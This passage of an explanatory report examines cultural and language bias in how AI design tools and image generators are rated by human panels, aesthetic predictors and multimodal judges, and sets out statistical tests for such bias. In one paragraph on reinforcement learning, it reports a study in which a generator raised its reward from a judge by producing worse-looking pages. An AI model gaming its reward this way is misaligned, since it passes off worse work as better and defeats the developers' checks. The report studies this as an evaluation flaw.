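Another problem with numerical ratings is that groups can use the same scale differently. On a seven-point scale, some people readily give a 1 or a 7, while others stay near the middle. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. Japanese and Chinese respondents, for example, have often used the middle of the scale more than Americans have. In the following invented example, 40% of raters belong to group E, which uses most of a seven-point scale, and 60% belong to group N, which stays near the middle.

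| | Group E's rating | Group N's rating | Average of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Page B | 3 | 5 | 4.2 |

Page A has the higher average, even though 60% of the raters prefer B. Group E has more influence because its ratings are further apart. Researchers can rescale each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, but this also removes real differences in how strongly people feel. Group E may care more about the choice between these two pages.

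Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem because a rater's caution or harshness doesn't change which page they pick. In the example, B would win 60% of the votes.

Extra answer options can bring back some differences in how people respond. Chatbot Arena's voters could say that both answers were bad, and people may differ in how readily they criticise. The designers in Peng and colleagues' study could choose between "better" and "much better", which is a short rating scale. If a benchmark gives more weight to "much better", a group that chooses it more readily will have more influence.

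Reading direction could also affect pairwise choices. Suppose people slightly favour the page they look at first, and that English readers start on the left and Arabic readers on the right. A site that always showed tool A on the left would then help A among English readers and hurt it among Arabic readers. Randomising which page goes on the left prevents this, but it does not help if "professional" means something different in the translated question, because raters would still be choosing by different standards.

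### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if people who see the same quality in a page tend to give the same answers, whatever their language or group. In symbols, for every level of the quality,

P(answer | quality, language) = P(answer | quality).

In an invented example, raters everywhere agree that page A scores 6 for simplicity and 4 for craftsmanship, and that page B scores 4 for simplicity and 6 for craftsmanship. When English speakers rate how "clean" a page is, they give simplicity 80% of the weight and craftsmanship 20%. Raters who answer the translated question reverse these weights.

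| | English question | Translated question |
|---|---|---|
| Page A | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 |
| Page B | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6 |

The two groups rank the pages in opposite orders, although they see the same things in them. A pairwise comparison would give the same misleading result.

Researchers usually test invariance with several questions about the same quality. For each language, they fit a model such as

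answer = a + b × quality + random error.

Here, a is the starting level of the answers, and b is how much the answers change with the quality. If b is the same in both languages for each question, researchers can compare the gap between two pages across the languages. To compare average ratings, they also need a to be the same. Otherwise, a translation that uses "gorgeous" for "attractive" could lower every rating and make raters in one country seem harder to please.

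Translated questionnaires don't automatically pass this test. The User Experience Questionnaire, for instance, has 26 pairs of opposite words, each rated on a seven-point scale. It was developed in German and now exists in more than 30 languages. A common check on a new version is whether answers to related questions rise and fall together. This helps find a badly translated word, but the answers would still move together if every word in the new version were slightly too strong.

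Some comparisons need less than full invariance. In their study of shapes and colours in ten countries, Lee and colleagues translated the rating scale but compared countries mainly through correlations. A correlation stays the same if one country's ratings are all half a point lower, or all evenly compressed towards the middle of the scale. The finding that tastes in rectangles are similar therefore doesn't depend on people in Turkey and Japan using the scale in the same way.

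A benchmark that asks only "Which project would you deliver to a client?" cannot use the model above, because one question is not enough to separate the quality of a page from the meaning of the question's words. Researchers could instead recruit bilingual raters, assign each at random to one language, and show both groups the same pairs of pages. Any difference in votes larger than chance would then come from the language of the question. Bilingual people may read a translation differently from people who speak only one of the languages, so this test could understate the effect of language.

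If a benchmark translated its briefs, recruited new raters and translated its question all at once, a change in the ranking could come from the tools, the raters' tastes or the wording of the question. Changing only the language of the briefs would show how the tools respond, provided the raters can read all the pages. No such experiment on AI-generated websites appears to have been published.

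## What automated judges and aesthetic predictors prefer

Paying people to compare thousands of designs in a dozen languages is expensive, so researchers often use AI models instead. Some prompt a general multimodal model to act as an automated judge. Others train a smaller model, such as an aesthetic predictor, which learns from human ratings to give any image a single beauty score. Both kinds of model learned from people's choices, but developers rarely record who those people were, so it is often unclear whose taste the models reflect.

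### From ratings to training

Researchers usually turn pairwise comparisons into a scoring model by adapting the Bradley-Terry model so that a neural network calculates each score from the image and the brief. They adjust the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If the data is numerical ratings, they train it to predict each image's average rating instead.

The finished model can score unrated images by applying patterns learned from the ratings. If raters usually chose the more colourful of two pages, a new page will tend to score higher for being colourful. Like the standard Bradley-Terry model, most scoring models do not account for who the rater was, so the majority's taste shapes the scores used for everyone.

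Developers use such scores to filter training data. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, trace an influential case. LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets, had collected 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. It used its own aesthetic predictor to select about 1.2 billion that had English captions and scored at least 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. A stricter selection, at 6.5 or above, left about 625,000. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on LAION's selection, so those versions could not learn from the images that the filter had removed.

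Scores can also act as rewards in reinforcement learning. A generator typically produces several answers to the same brief, a judge scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *WebGen-R1* (2026), a method for training website generators, uses a multimodal model to rate each site's appearance from 0 to 5 from screenshots, provided the code passes some basic checks. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) combines three scores, for whether a page runs, how it looks, and how it looks in use.

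This kind of training can reward flaws that the judge does not detect. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a generator could get a higher reward from a judge of interactive pages by making the pages look worse. The remedy was a penalty for any page that looked clearly worse than a reference page. A judge that cannot tell good Arabic typography from bad might allow a similar problem, and an English reference page would not prevent it.

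*AlignUI* (2026), a method for fitting AI-generated interfaces to users' tastes, uses preference data from English-speaking participants only. The paper lists this as a limitation because preferred colours and layouts may differ between cultures.

Finally, automated scores can replace human votes on a leaderboard. For interfaces, they are an imperfect substitute even apart from cultural differences. In a review of earlier work, Peng and colleagues report that general multimodal models agreed only moderately with people about interface designs. UIClip, a smaller model trained to score design quality, agreed more closely with professional designers.

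*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces a preference for attractive faces from human rankings to a simulated leaderboard. In the study, 47 people ranked pictures of faces that were all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when comparing two real photographs. This happened when they were asked to judge image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. In a leaderboard simulated from the rankings, attractive generated faces scored about 124 Elo points higher than less attractive real ones.

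Scoring models trained on other people's choices showed the same leaning. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial features one at a time, and attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models they tested. They then used one of these models to refine pictures made from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For one generator, the average attractiveness of the faces, as estimated by another model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters' shared taste in colour or layout could override a prompt in the same way, although this study did not compare cultures.

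### The ratings behind the LAION predictor

Taylor and colleagues reconstructed how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made the aesthetic predictor. He combined three collections of rated images and, by his own account, chose the model and the mix of data based on what looked best to him.

| Collection | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | users of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 |
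| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The photographers supplied more than 99% of the ratings but only 60% of the images. The predictor learned from one average score per image, so one enthusiast's rating of a generated image could count as much as the combined ratings of 210 photographers. Just over 300 enthusiasts therefore determined the target scores for 40% of the training images. The 50 most active people in SAC gave 87% of its ratings.

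Taylor and colleagues conclude that most of the raters were English-speaking photographers or Western AI enthusiasts. They infer this from the language of the contest site, who had internet access at the time, and a note by SAC's creator, who assumed that most participants lived in the United States and Europe. They are probably right, but none of the three collections seems to have recorded where its raters lived.

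The contest votes also meant something different from the other ratings, because users of the photography site judged each picture against a theme, such as skyscapes. AVA reports that photographs on themes such as fear got lower scores. The predictor treats all these votes as ratings of how much people like an image, so it may mark down a picture for its sombre subject.

### Culture or medium

To find out which images the predictor rates highly, Taylor and colleagues used it to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, the usual threshold for a high-quality image. The table shows ten of the museum's nineteen departments.

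| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
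| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

No African, Islamic or Egyptian work scored 6.5 or more. Collection size doesn't explain this, because about one image in 1,400 across the whole museum scored that high, and at that rate the Islamic and Egyptian departments would each have had about nine. All the top images were by Western or Japanese artists, and Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor scores the world's art by Western taste.

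The lowest-scoring departments don't fit that explanation. Greek and Roman art is central to the Western tradition, yet it has the lowest median of any department and no images above 6.5, where an average collection of its size would have about 21. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania. These low-scoring departments all consist largely of objects, such as statues, vases and jewellery. Museums often photograph objects against a plain background, and pictures like that don't win photography contests. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the predictor's tendency to give flat, figurative pictures higher scores explains part of the pattern.

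The medium doesn't fully explain the scores either. None of the many Chinese and Indian paintings in the museum's Asian department reached 6.5. Two landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 60 high-scoring Japanese prints. The Islamic department includes illustrated manuscripts, but only 15 of its images reached 6.

A preference for realism may explain much of the remaining difference in scores. Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose paintings are mostly Western. The median score was 5.89 for Impressionism but 4.96 for Abstract Expressionism. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. Persian miniatures and Chinese ink landscapes could also score low because their artists, like Picasso, were not aiming for photographic realism.

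A preference for realism affects cultures unequally, since some artistic traditions value realism more than others. But it calls for a different remedy than a bias against particular cultures would. To separate the two, researchers could compare the scores given to pictures from several cultures that match in medium, subject and realism.

Among the web images that LAION filtered, captions that mentioned Muslims or Jews were less common above the 6.5 threshold than chance would predict, while those that mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more common. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people did better than those that mentioned European people, but this may be weak evidence of what the predictor prefers, since people describing a picture often don't mention that someone is white.

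It is unclear how much the predictor affects the newest image generators, because developers now disclose little about their training data. The audit did not test websites or interfaces.

### Six judges and two groups of raters

Researchers can compare a general multimodal model's ratings with those of people from different countries, since there is no short list of rating collections to inspect. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did this with VOIR DIRE, a set of 626 AI-generated images, each with a question to answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the images show American food, people, clothing, buildings and symbols, and half show their counterparts from mainland China.

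The researchers looked for questions that might divide the two cultures. Many Americans, for example, associate convenience store food with low quality, while in China it has a reputation for being fresh and reliable. They excluded a cup of instant noodles because both groups rated it alike in a trial. They also excluded a question about whether a dark suit was suitable for a law firm, since a dress code could answer it.

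Five American and five Chinese annotators, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, rated the images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, far higher than the 0.19 and 0.25 that designers reached in the studies of graphics and app screens. Yet the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. The groups did agree about which culture each image showed, so they were not simply misreading the pictures.

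These figures exaggerate how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the researchers selected items likely to cause disagreement. Even so, 227 images averaged at least 4 with both groups, and another 39 averaged at most 2 with both. Much of the remaining disagreement was about American and Chinese images as a whole. American annotators rated the American images 2.2 points higher on average, while Chinese annotators rated the Chinese images 0.85 points higher. Within narrower categories, such as Chinese food, the two groups' ratings were slightly positively correlated (0.04 to 0.39).

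Lee, Sharma and colleagues then tested six automated judges, three from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Each judge rated every image under ten sets of instructions, producing 37,560 ratings. On average, these ratings differed from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03 points and from the American annotators' by 1.37 points, and the gap between those two figures came entirely from the Chinese images.

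| Images | Judges' average error against American ratings | Judges' average error against Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The judges rated the American images 0.16 points higher than the Chinese ones, so this result does not show that they generally prefer Chinese things. The result arose mainly because they rarely gave low scores. Only 6% to 16% of each judge's ratings were 1 or 2. On the 213 images that the Americans had rated 2 or lower on average, the judges gave a 1 or 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

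An invented judge that gives every image a 4 shows how this affects the errors.

| | American rating | Chinese rating | Judge | Error against American rating | Error against Chinese rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese snack | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| American snack | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The judge's average error is 1.5 against the American ratings and 0.25 against the Chinese ones, even though it has no aesthetic preferences. It fits the Chinese ratings better only because Chinese annotators rated the Chinese snack higher than American annotators did. If the set had contained more American images that Chinese annotators disliked, the same judge could have seemed pro-American.

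Lee, Sharma and colleagues believe that the judges also lean towards the Chinese view for some reason besides their shortage of low scores, because part of the gap remained when they told the judges to answer as Americans. But even with the most effective version of that instruction, the judges gave low scores to only 22% to 27% of the images that Americans disliked, so the shortage could still explain much of the remaining gap.

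Every judge's ratings also correlated more closely with the Chinese ratings than with the American ones. Adding a point to every rating could not cause this. However, the judges rated the two sets of images almost alike, while the American ratings of the two sets differed by 2.2 points and the Chinese ratings by only 0.85. That alone could weaken the judges' correlation with the American ratings.

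### What changed the judges' ratings

Telling an automated judge whom to imitate had a moderate effect. Some instructions asked for the view of a typical American or Chinese person, and others added an age range and a list of social media sites. The average error against annotators from the culture in the image was 0.81 points when the persona matched that culture and 1.09 when it did not. Adding the age range and social media sites made almost no difference.

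Lee, Sharma and colleagues measured which way the judges leaned on Chinese images, using a scale where −1 is the Chinese annotators' average and +1 is the Americans'. The judges' position was −0.35 across all ten sets of instructions, and −0.20 when given an American persona. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint.

Writing the instructions in simplified Chinese instead of English changed the judges' correlation with either group only slightly, by less than 0.06. Translating a judge's instructions into a language therefore probably won't bring its ratings closer to the taste of people who speak that language.

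Example ratings made the problem worse. The researchers showed the judges five other images with human ratings, one for each point on the scale, to demonstrate how to use low scores. The judges gave no more low scores, but they gave more 5s. Their position on Chinese images moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The results were similar whether the example ratings came from American or Chinese annotators, so American examples did not make the judges rate more like Americans.

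The country where a model was developed also mattered little. On Chinese images, the American-made judges had an average error of 1.00 against Chinese ratings and 1.74 against American ratings, while the Chinese-made judges had errors of 0.88 and 1.92. Choosing a judge made in the target country would not be enough to ensure that its ratings represent people there.

The main findings held up in a small check with 60 real photographs, although the lean towards Chinese ratings on Chinese images was less than half as large. But ten young annotators cannot represent two countries, and the images included no websites. As with human raters, the shortage of low scores would do less harm in pairwise comparisons than in a system that uses scores out of five to reward a generator.

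### Cultural accuracy and visual quality

VOIR DIRE mostly concerns questions with no correct answer, but other studies test whether automatic scores can detect cultural mistakes. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,637 images of customs and social occasions in ten countries, including India, Japan, Iran, Brazil, Poland and South Africa. Each image was assessed by three raters who were born and grew up in the country it was about. They rated how well it matched the prompt, including details that the prompt left unstated. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding should include a sacred fire even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

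The raters found something missing or wrong 44% of the time. Nayak and colleagues then compared the ratings with several automatic metrics. The table shows how well two of the best metrics, UnifiedReward and VIEScore, correlated with people's ratings, and how well people's ratings correlated with each other.

| What the raters judged | Best automatic metric | Correlation with people | Correlation between people |
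|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Overall score | VIEScore | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The metrics seem to match human ratings poorly, but the raters did not agree closely with one another either. UnifiedReward's agreement with raters on how well images matched the prompt was not far below the raters' agreement with one another. Its correlation with their ratings of image quality, which covered faults such as distorted hands or unnatural scenes, was only 0.17. DeQA, which was trained specifically to assess image quality, had a correlation of about zero.

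The explanations for automatic scores were often poor, even when the scores themselves were reasonable. VIEScore uses GPT-4o and explains each score in words. Nayak and colleagues had four language models rate how well these explanations matched the problems that people had reported, and the average rating was 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the same detailed guidelines as the human raters increased the average to 2.37 and the correlation for matching the prompt from 0.30 to 0.32. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

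The study also shows why cultural accuracy and visual quality need separate scores. Raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with their scores for matching the prompt (0.68) than with their scores for image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues note that image quality often mattered most in earlier side-by-side comparisons of generated images. A model trained on such comparisons could therefore reward an attractive picture of the wrong ceremony. HPSv2, one such model, performed relatively poorly on the overall score.

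*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested editing as a way to correct culturally inaccurate images. The researchers asked five AI image editors to make pictures more representative of China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States, and repeated the request five times. Seventeen experts, two or three per country, rated the original and edited images for their own country. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches a text, rose by about 0.7% on average between the original and the fifth edit, while the experts' scores fell by roughly 40%.

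The experts' score averages cultural representation and image quality, so that fall doesn't measure lost cultural accuracy alone. The score fell by 54% for American images and 55% for Nigerian ones, but by only about 17% for Kenyan ones. If the editors' main weakness were ignorance of non-Western cultures, the American images should have fared much better. Repeated editing probably damaged the images in general, as well as removing cultural details.

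This would also explain why an aesthetic predictor (not LAION's) matched the experts much better than CLIPScore did. Its correlation with the experts' combined score was 0.78, compared with 0.42 for CLIPScore. The predictor may have detected blurred faces and ruined textures but no cultural mistakes. It also overrated the worst images, often giving about 3 to 3.5 to those that people rated close to 1.

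The researchers also built a metric for culture. It finds relevant text on Wikipedia, turns it into yes-or-no questions and has a multimodal model answer them about the image. They report that its choice of best image matched the experts' 74% of the time, and its choice of worst image 84%. However, the results by country and editor average about 48% and 67%, while guessing among four images would give 25%. Since the images usually got worse with each edit, always choosing the original as best and the last edit as worst might also have done well.

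A more recent attempt, *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026), trains a scoring model to check images for cultural details that the prompt leaves unstated. Its scores correlated with human judgements of cultural accuracy at 0.53. The model scores an image in about a fifth of a second, which is fast enough to serve as a reward for training an image generator, but the researchers have not yet used it that way.

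### Simulated viewers

If one judge cannot represent several countries, a developer might ask it to play many different viewers and average their answers. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested this idea on the same photographs and paintings they had used to study whether a rater's profile predicts taste. For every real rating, they gave a multimodal model a short description of the rater and asked it to rate the image as that person. For the LAPIS paintings, the descriptions included nationality, age, gender, education and interest in art.

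The researchers then checked whether the simulated viewers reproduced the differences between nationalities. Suppose that French raters gave a painting 10 points more than Polish raters did, and that the simulated French viewers gave it 4 points more than the simulated Polish ones. The real gap, q, is 10 and the predicted gap, p, is 4. Over all paintings and pairs of nationalities,

agreement = Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²).

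A value of 1 means the predicted gaps were always proportional to the real ones, 0 means the two were unrelated, and a negative value means the predicted gaps tended to be in the opposite direction.

Agreement between the model's predictions and people's real ratings was 0.121 when the ratings came from the same people whose descriptions the model had received. To test whether this reflected nationality or just those particular people, the researchers split each national group at random and compared the predictions for one half with the ratings of the other. Agreement fell to 0.021, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

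Part of the fall could be noise, since an average over half a group is less reliable than one over the whole group. But when the researchers compared the predictions for each half with the ratings of the same people, agreement was still 0.092. The simulated viewers had therefore matched something about the individuals in the sample that did not extend to others from their country. For example, if a Polish rater is described as having little interest in art, the model might predict a lower rating. That prediction could match the rater's even if the model had learned nothing about Polish taste.

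The results differed for other groups. Agreement on the gaps between people with more and less interest in art was 0.229 when checked against other raters, mostly because interested people rated paintings higher in general. For one set of photographs, the model predicted the gaps between levels of photographic experience in the wrong direction, with an agreement of −0.126. Yet the comments the model wrote for those viewers contained enough clues for a simple program to predict their experience fairly well, so a simulated viewer's comments can be convincing even when its ratings are wrong.

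The descriptions also did not improve predictions of the average rating for photographs. After the researchers adjusted the scores to match the human scale, a single answer without a description was slightly more accurate than a panel of simulated viewers. The simulated viewers all agreed on the score for 42% to 53% of the photographs, depending on the collection and the run. The panel did better on paintings, but the instructions for the two methods differed in other ways, so the descriptions may not have been the reason.

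Simulated viewers did not clearly help as critics either. The researchers had them suggest changes to 100 photographs, passed the suggestions to an AI image editor, and used the LAION predictor to choose the best results. The predictor's score rose by 0.170 points on average, compared with 0.187 when the editor worked through eight general instructions that were not tailored to the photograph. No people judged the edited pictures, so these figures show only what raises the LAION predictor's score.

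All of these tests used one small, older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and always took its most likely rating, so a description that made another rating more likely, but not the most likely, would have had no visible effect. In VOIR DIRE, personas did move larger and newer judges in the expected direction, so better models may simulate viewers better. But VOIR DIRE compared each persona with only five people from the persona's country, and did not check the results against a second group from the same country.

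## Testing a benchmark for cultural and language bias

Testing a benchmark for cultural bias still requires raters from each country, because simulated viewers cannot yet replace them. No published ranking of AI web-design tools appears to have repeated the same comparisons with panels from several countries. The statistical methods for doing so already exist, and researchers have used them to compare how different groups choose between universities, kinds of sushi and contestants on a television show.

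### The steps of a test

Suppose a benchmark ranks ten tools that build online shops, and its target population is people who shop online in Britain and South Korea, half from each country. To test whether the ranking suits both countries, researchers could:

1. recruit a panel of these shoppers in each country
2. record each rater's country, time spent abroad, languages, age, profession, design training and device
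3. show both panels the same pairs of pages, in random left-right order
4. collect the same number of votes from each rater
5. fit a separate ranking to each panel's votes
6. check whether the two rankings differ by more than chance would explain.

Voting sites for a single country don't provide this kind of test, because their users see different material. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a site for Chinese users where some of the strongest models in English, such as Claude 3.5, did not rank in the top group. But those users wrote their own prompts, about 68% of which asked for information. The site also offered more Chinese models and had six voting options instead of Arena's four. Ties made up 15% of votes, compared with 36% in a sample from Arena, and Zheng and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the voting options. Claude's position matched its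 position in Arena's Chinese-language category, so its lower ranking may be due to how well it writes Chinese. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's voting site and warns that its rankings also depend on the mix of prompts and on who chooses to vote.

Collecting the same number of votes from each rater keeps faster raters from counting more. In *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley-Terry Model*, Seymour, Sirl and colleagues (2020) had 224 residents of Dar es Salaam compare parts of the city by affluence. Men were 60% of the raters but made 72% of the comparisons, because women took longer over each one.

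### Random halves as a baseline

Any two groups of voters will produce slightly different rankings. To estimate how much difference to expect by chance, researchers can split the British panel randomly in half, fit a ranking to each half and measure the gap between the two rankings. They repeat this many times, do the same with the Korean panel, and then compare British halves with Korean halves. The comparison between countries also uses halves because smaller samples give noisier rankings, so the samples need to be kept to a similar size.

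If two tools are evenly matched and each half casts 200 independent votes, the halves' preferences for tool A will differ by about 4 percentage points on average by chance. A typical gap of 4 points between British and Korean halves would not be evidence of a national difference, but a typical gap of 12 points would be strong evidence. In VOIR DIRE, American and Chinese annotators differed far more between groups than within them, but the study used images chosen to divide them.

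*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea as a permutation test. The test pools both groups' votes on each pair, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and measures the difference again. If fewer than 5% of these splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Rastogi and colleagues used a related test for rankings and found that sushi preferences differed by age, gender and region of residence.

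They also prove that if each group has compared every pair only once, no test can reliably detect a difference between the groups without assumptions about how preferences across pairs are related. UI-Bench has about three votes for each pair of tools on each brief. Dividing them between two countries would leave one or two per country, which is too few to show much about individual briefs.

Researchers should reshuffle whole raters instead of single design votes. A rater who loves dense pages may vote for them 21 times. Reshuffling single votes would scatter those 21 across both groups, making the random groups more alike than two real groups of people would be. An ordinary difference between two panels could then be mistaken for a cultural one.

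Another check is whether members of a group agree more with one another than with everyone else. *GRASP* (2023), a method for studying people who label data, measures both kinds of agreement. In one dataset, raters aged 18 to 30 scored 0.115 among themselves and 0.107 with others. Those aged 30 to 50 scored 0.089 and 0.104, so they agreed slightly less with one another than with outsiders. If Korean raters did the same, "Korean taste" would be a poor description of what they had in common.

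### Adding groups to the Bradley-Terry model

Separate rankings show each group's order, but a single model for both groups makes it easier to test the difference. If λ_i is the natural logarithm of tool i's strength, the usual Bradley-Terry model becomes

ln[P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = λ_i − λ_j.

Seymour and colleagues let each group of judges adjust each item's strength. With δ_gi as group g's adjustment for tool i,

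ln[P_g(i beats j) / P_g(j beats i)] = (λ_i + δ_gi) − (λ_j + δ_gj).

Suppose British raters prefer tool A to tool B 60% of the time and Korean raters do so 35% of the time. The left-hand side is ln(60/40) = 0.41 for the British and ln(35/65) = −0.62 for the Koreans. If the British are the baseline, with adjustments of zero, the Korean adjustment for A relative to B is −1.02.

The adjustment must differ between tools, because being equally harsh on every tool doesn't change a judge's pairwise choices. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example in which 303 students in Vienna chose between six European universities for a semester abroad. When the university in Barcelona is otherwise evenly matched with another, the fitted model gives a student who knows no Spanish a 44% chance of choosing Barcelona and a 13% chance of having no preference. A student with good Spanish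 has a 75% chance of choosing Barcelona.

A likelihood-ratio test asks whether the adjustments are needed. Researchers fit the model with and without them and calculate

LR = 2 × (ln L_with − ln L_without),

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the actual votes. If 60 of 100 British votes and 35 of 100 Korean votes go to A, LR is 12.7. With two tools and two groups that have the same preferences, LR would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence of a difference. If the counts were 55 and 50, LR would be only 0.5.

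The threshold rises with the number of extra terms, which is

(number of groups − 1) × (number of tools − 1).

For two countries and ten tools, there are nine extra terms and the threshold is 16.9. A result above it shows that at least one tool's relative strength differs between the countries. It doesn't show that the difference is large or that culture caused it. With 100,000 independent votes per country, a gap of one percentage point would exceed the threshold in the two-tool test. A result below the threshold may only mean that there were too few votes to detect a difference.

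The test also assumes that votes are independent, but votes by the same person tend to be alike. If this halves the information in the data, LR will be about twice as large as it should be. With two countries and ten tools, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would then give one about half the time. Keeping each rater's votes together when reshuffling avoids this problem. Researchers can also add a term for each rater's personal taste, though Cattelan notes that such models are harder to fit.

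To learn why the countries differ, researchers could replace the nine adjustments with one that depends on a measured feature, such as colourfulness. The model would estimate how much more or less Korean raters favour a colourful page than British raters do. This needs fewer votes, but it will miss any difference unrelated to colour.

### Separating taste from legibility

British and Korean raters may disagree about an English web page because some of them cannot read it easily, rather than because their tastes in design differ. A crossed experiment can separate these two effects by showing each group the same layouts with English text and with Korean text.

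The table shows invented figures for the share of raters who prefer a dense layout to a sparse one. For now, we assume that each group reads only its own language.

| | English text | Korean text |
|---|---|---|
| British raters | 50% | 40% |
| Korean raters | 48% | 62% |

The averages of the rows and columns separate three effects:

- **Taste:** Korean raters choose the dense layout 55% of the time on average and British raters 45%, a gap of 10 points.
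- **Legibility:** Raters choose the dense layout 56% of the time when they can read the text and 44% when they cannot, a gap of 12 points.
- **Script:** The dense layout gets 51% with Korean text and 49% with English text, so it looks slightly better in Korean to both groups combined.

In a study that used only English pages, Korean raters would appear to like the dense layout slightly less than British raters did (48% against 50%), because their difficulty in reading the text would hide their taste for dense pages. If the study showed each group pages in its own language, the gap would be 12 points, which is close to the real difference in taste but slightly too large because of the script.

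The calculation assumes that unreadable text affects both panels equally, but many Koreans read some English, while few British people read any Korean. Researchers could record how well each rater reads both languages, or add a version in Georgian, which hardly anyone in either panel would understand. Differences in reading ability could not explain a gap between the panels on the Georgian pages, although people may judge unreadable pages differently from pages they would use.

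The experiment should use fixed layouts, because an AI tool might produce a different page if the brief were in Korean. Translators would need to keep the text to a similar length on the page, or the same layout might be crowded in one language and half empty in the other. Designers would also need to choose fonts of similar quality.

### Checking that the question means the same

To check the raters' question for measurement invariance, researchers can first have a translator put the Korean version back into English without seeing the original. This should expose obvious changes in meaning. Researchers can then ask a few people in each country to explain, in their own words, what they based their choices on.

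Control pairs can reveal larger misunderstandings. A pair might consist of an intact page and a copy in which the text overlaps the buttons. Nearly everyone in both panels should choose the intact page. If 98% of one panel do so but only 80% of the other, the second panel may have misunderstood the instructions or paid too little attention. Control pairs cannot reveal subtler differences in meaning, so those require the randomised test with bilingual raters.

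UI-Bench's question leaves the client undefined. A benchmark could address this by adapting a method from *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), which asks people how a member of another group would answer. It could ask raters which site they would rather use, and then which site shoppers in their own country would choose. If the two panels differed only on the second question, the cause would be their expectations of other people, not their own taste.

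### Country, age, profession and device

Suppose that in both countries, people under 35 prefer tool A 60% of the time and older people prefer it 40% of the time. If the British panel is 30% under 35 and the Korean panel is 80% under 35, the British panel will choose A 46% of the time and the Korean panel 56%. The test will show a 10-point gap between the countries that comes entirely from the panels' different age mixes.

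The best way to isolate the effect of nationality is to recruit the same mix of ages and professions in each country. All raters should use the same kind of device, because a page's layout may change on a phone. Researchers can also adjust for several characteristics in one model, as Petrova and colleagues do for age, ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE. But this works only when the groups overlap. If every Korean rater is a student with a phone and every British rater is a designer with a laptop, no model can separate the effects of nationality, profession and device.

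Another method searches for the rater traits that are linked to differences in judgment. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2009), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, fit one model to all raters and test whether the strengths change with each trait. They then split the raters by the trait with the strongest evidence of a change and repeat the process within each group.

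In one example of the method, 192 people judged the attractiveness of six contestants on *Germany's Next Topmodel* from photographs. The method first separated people over 52 from the rest. It then split the younger group into those who had watched the season regularly and those who had not, and split the second of these groups by gender. In a design test, the method might show that profession or device matters more than country, but it would be hard to separate the effects of these traits in a panel where they almost always go together.

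### How many votes a test needs

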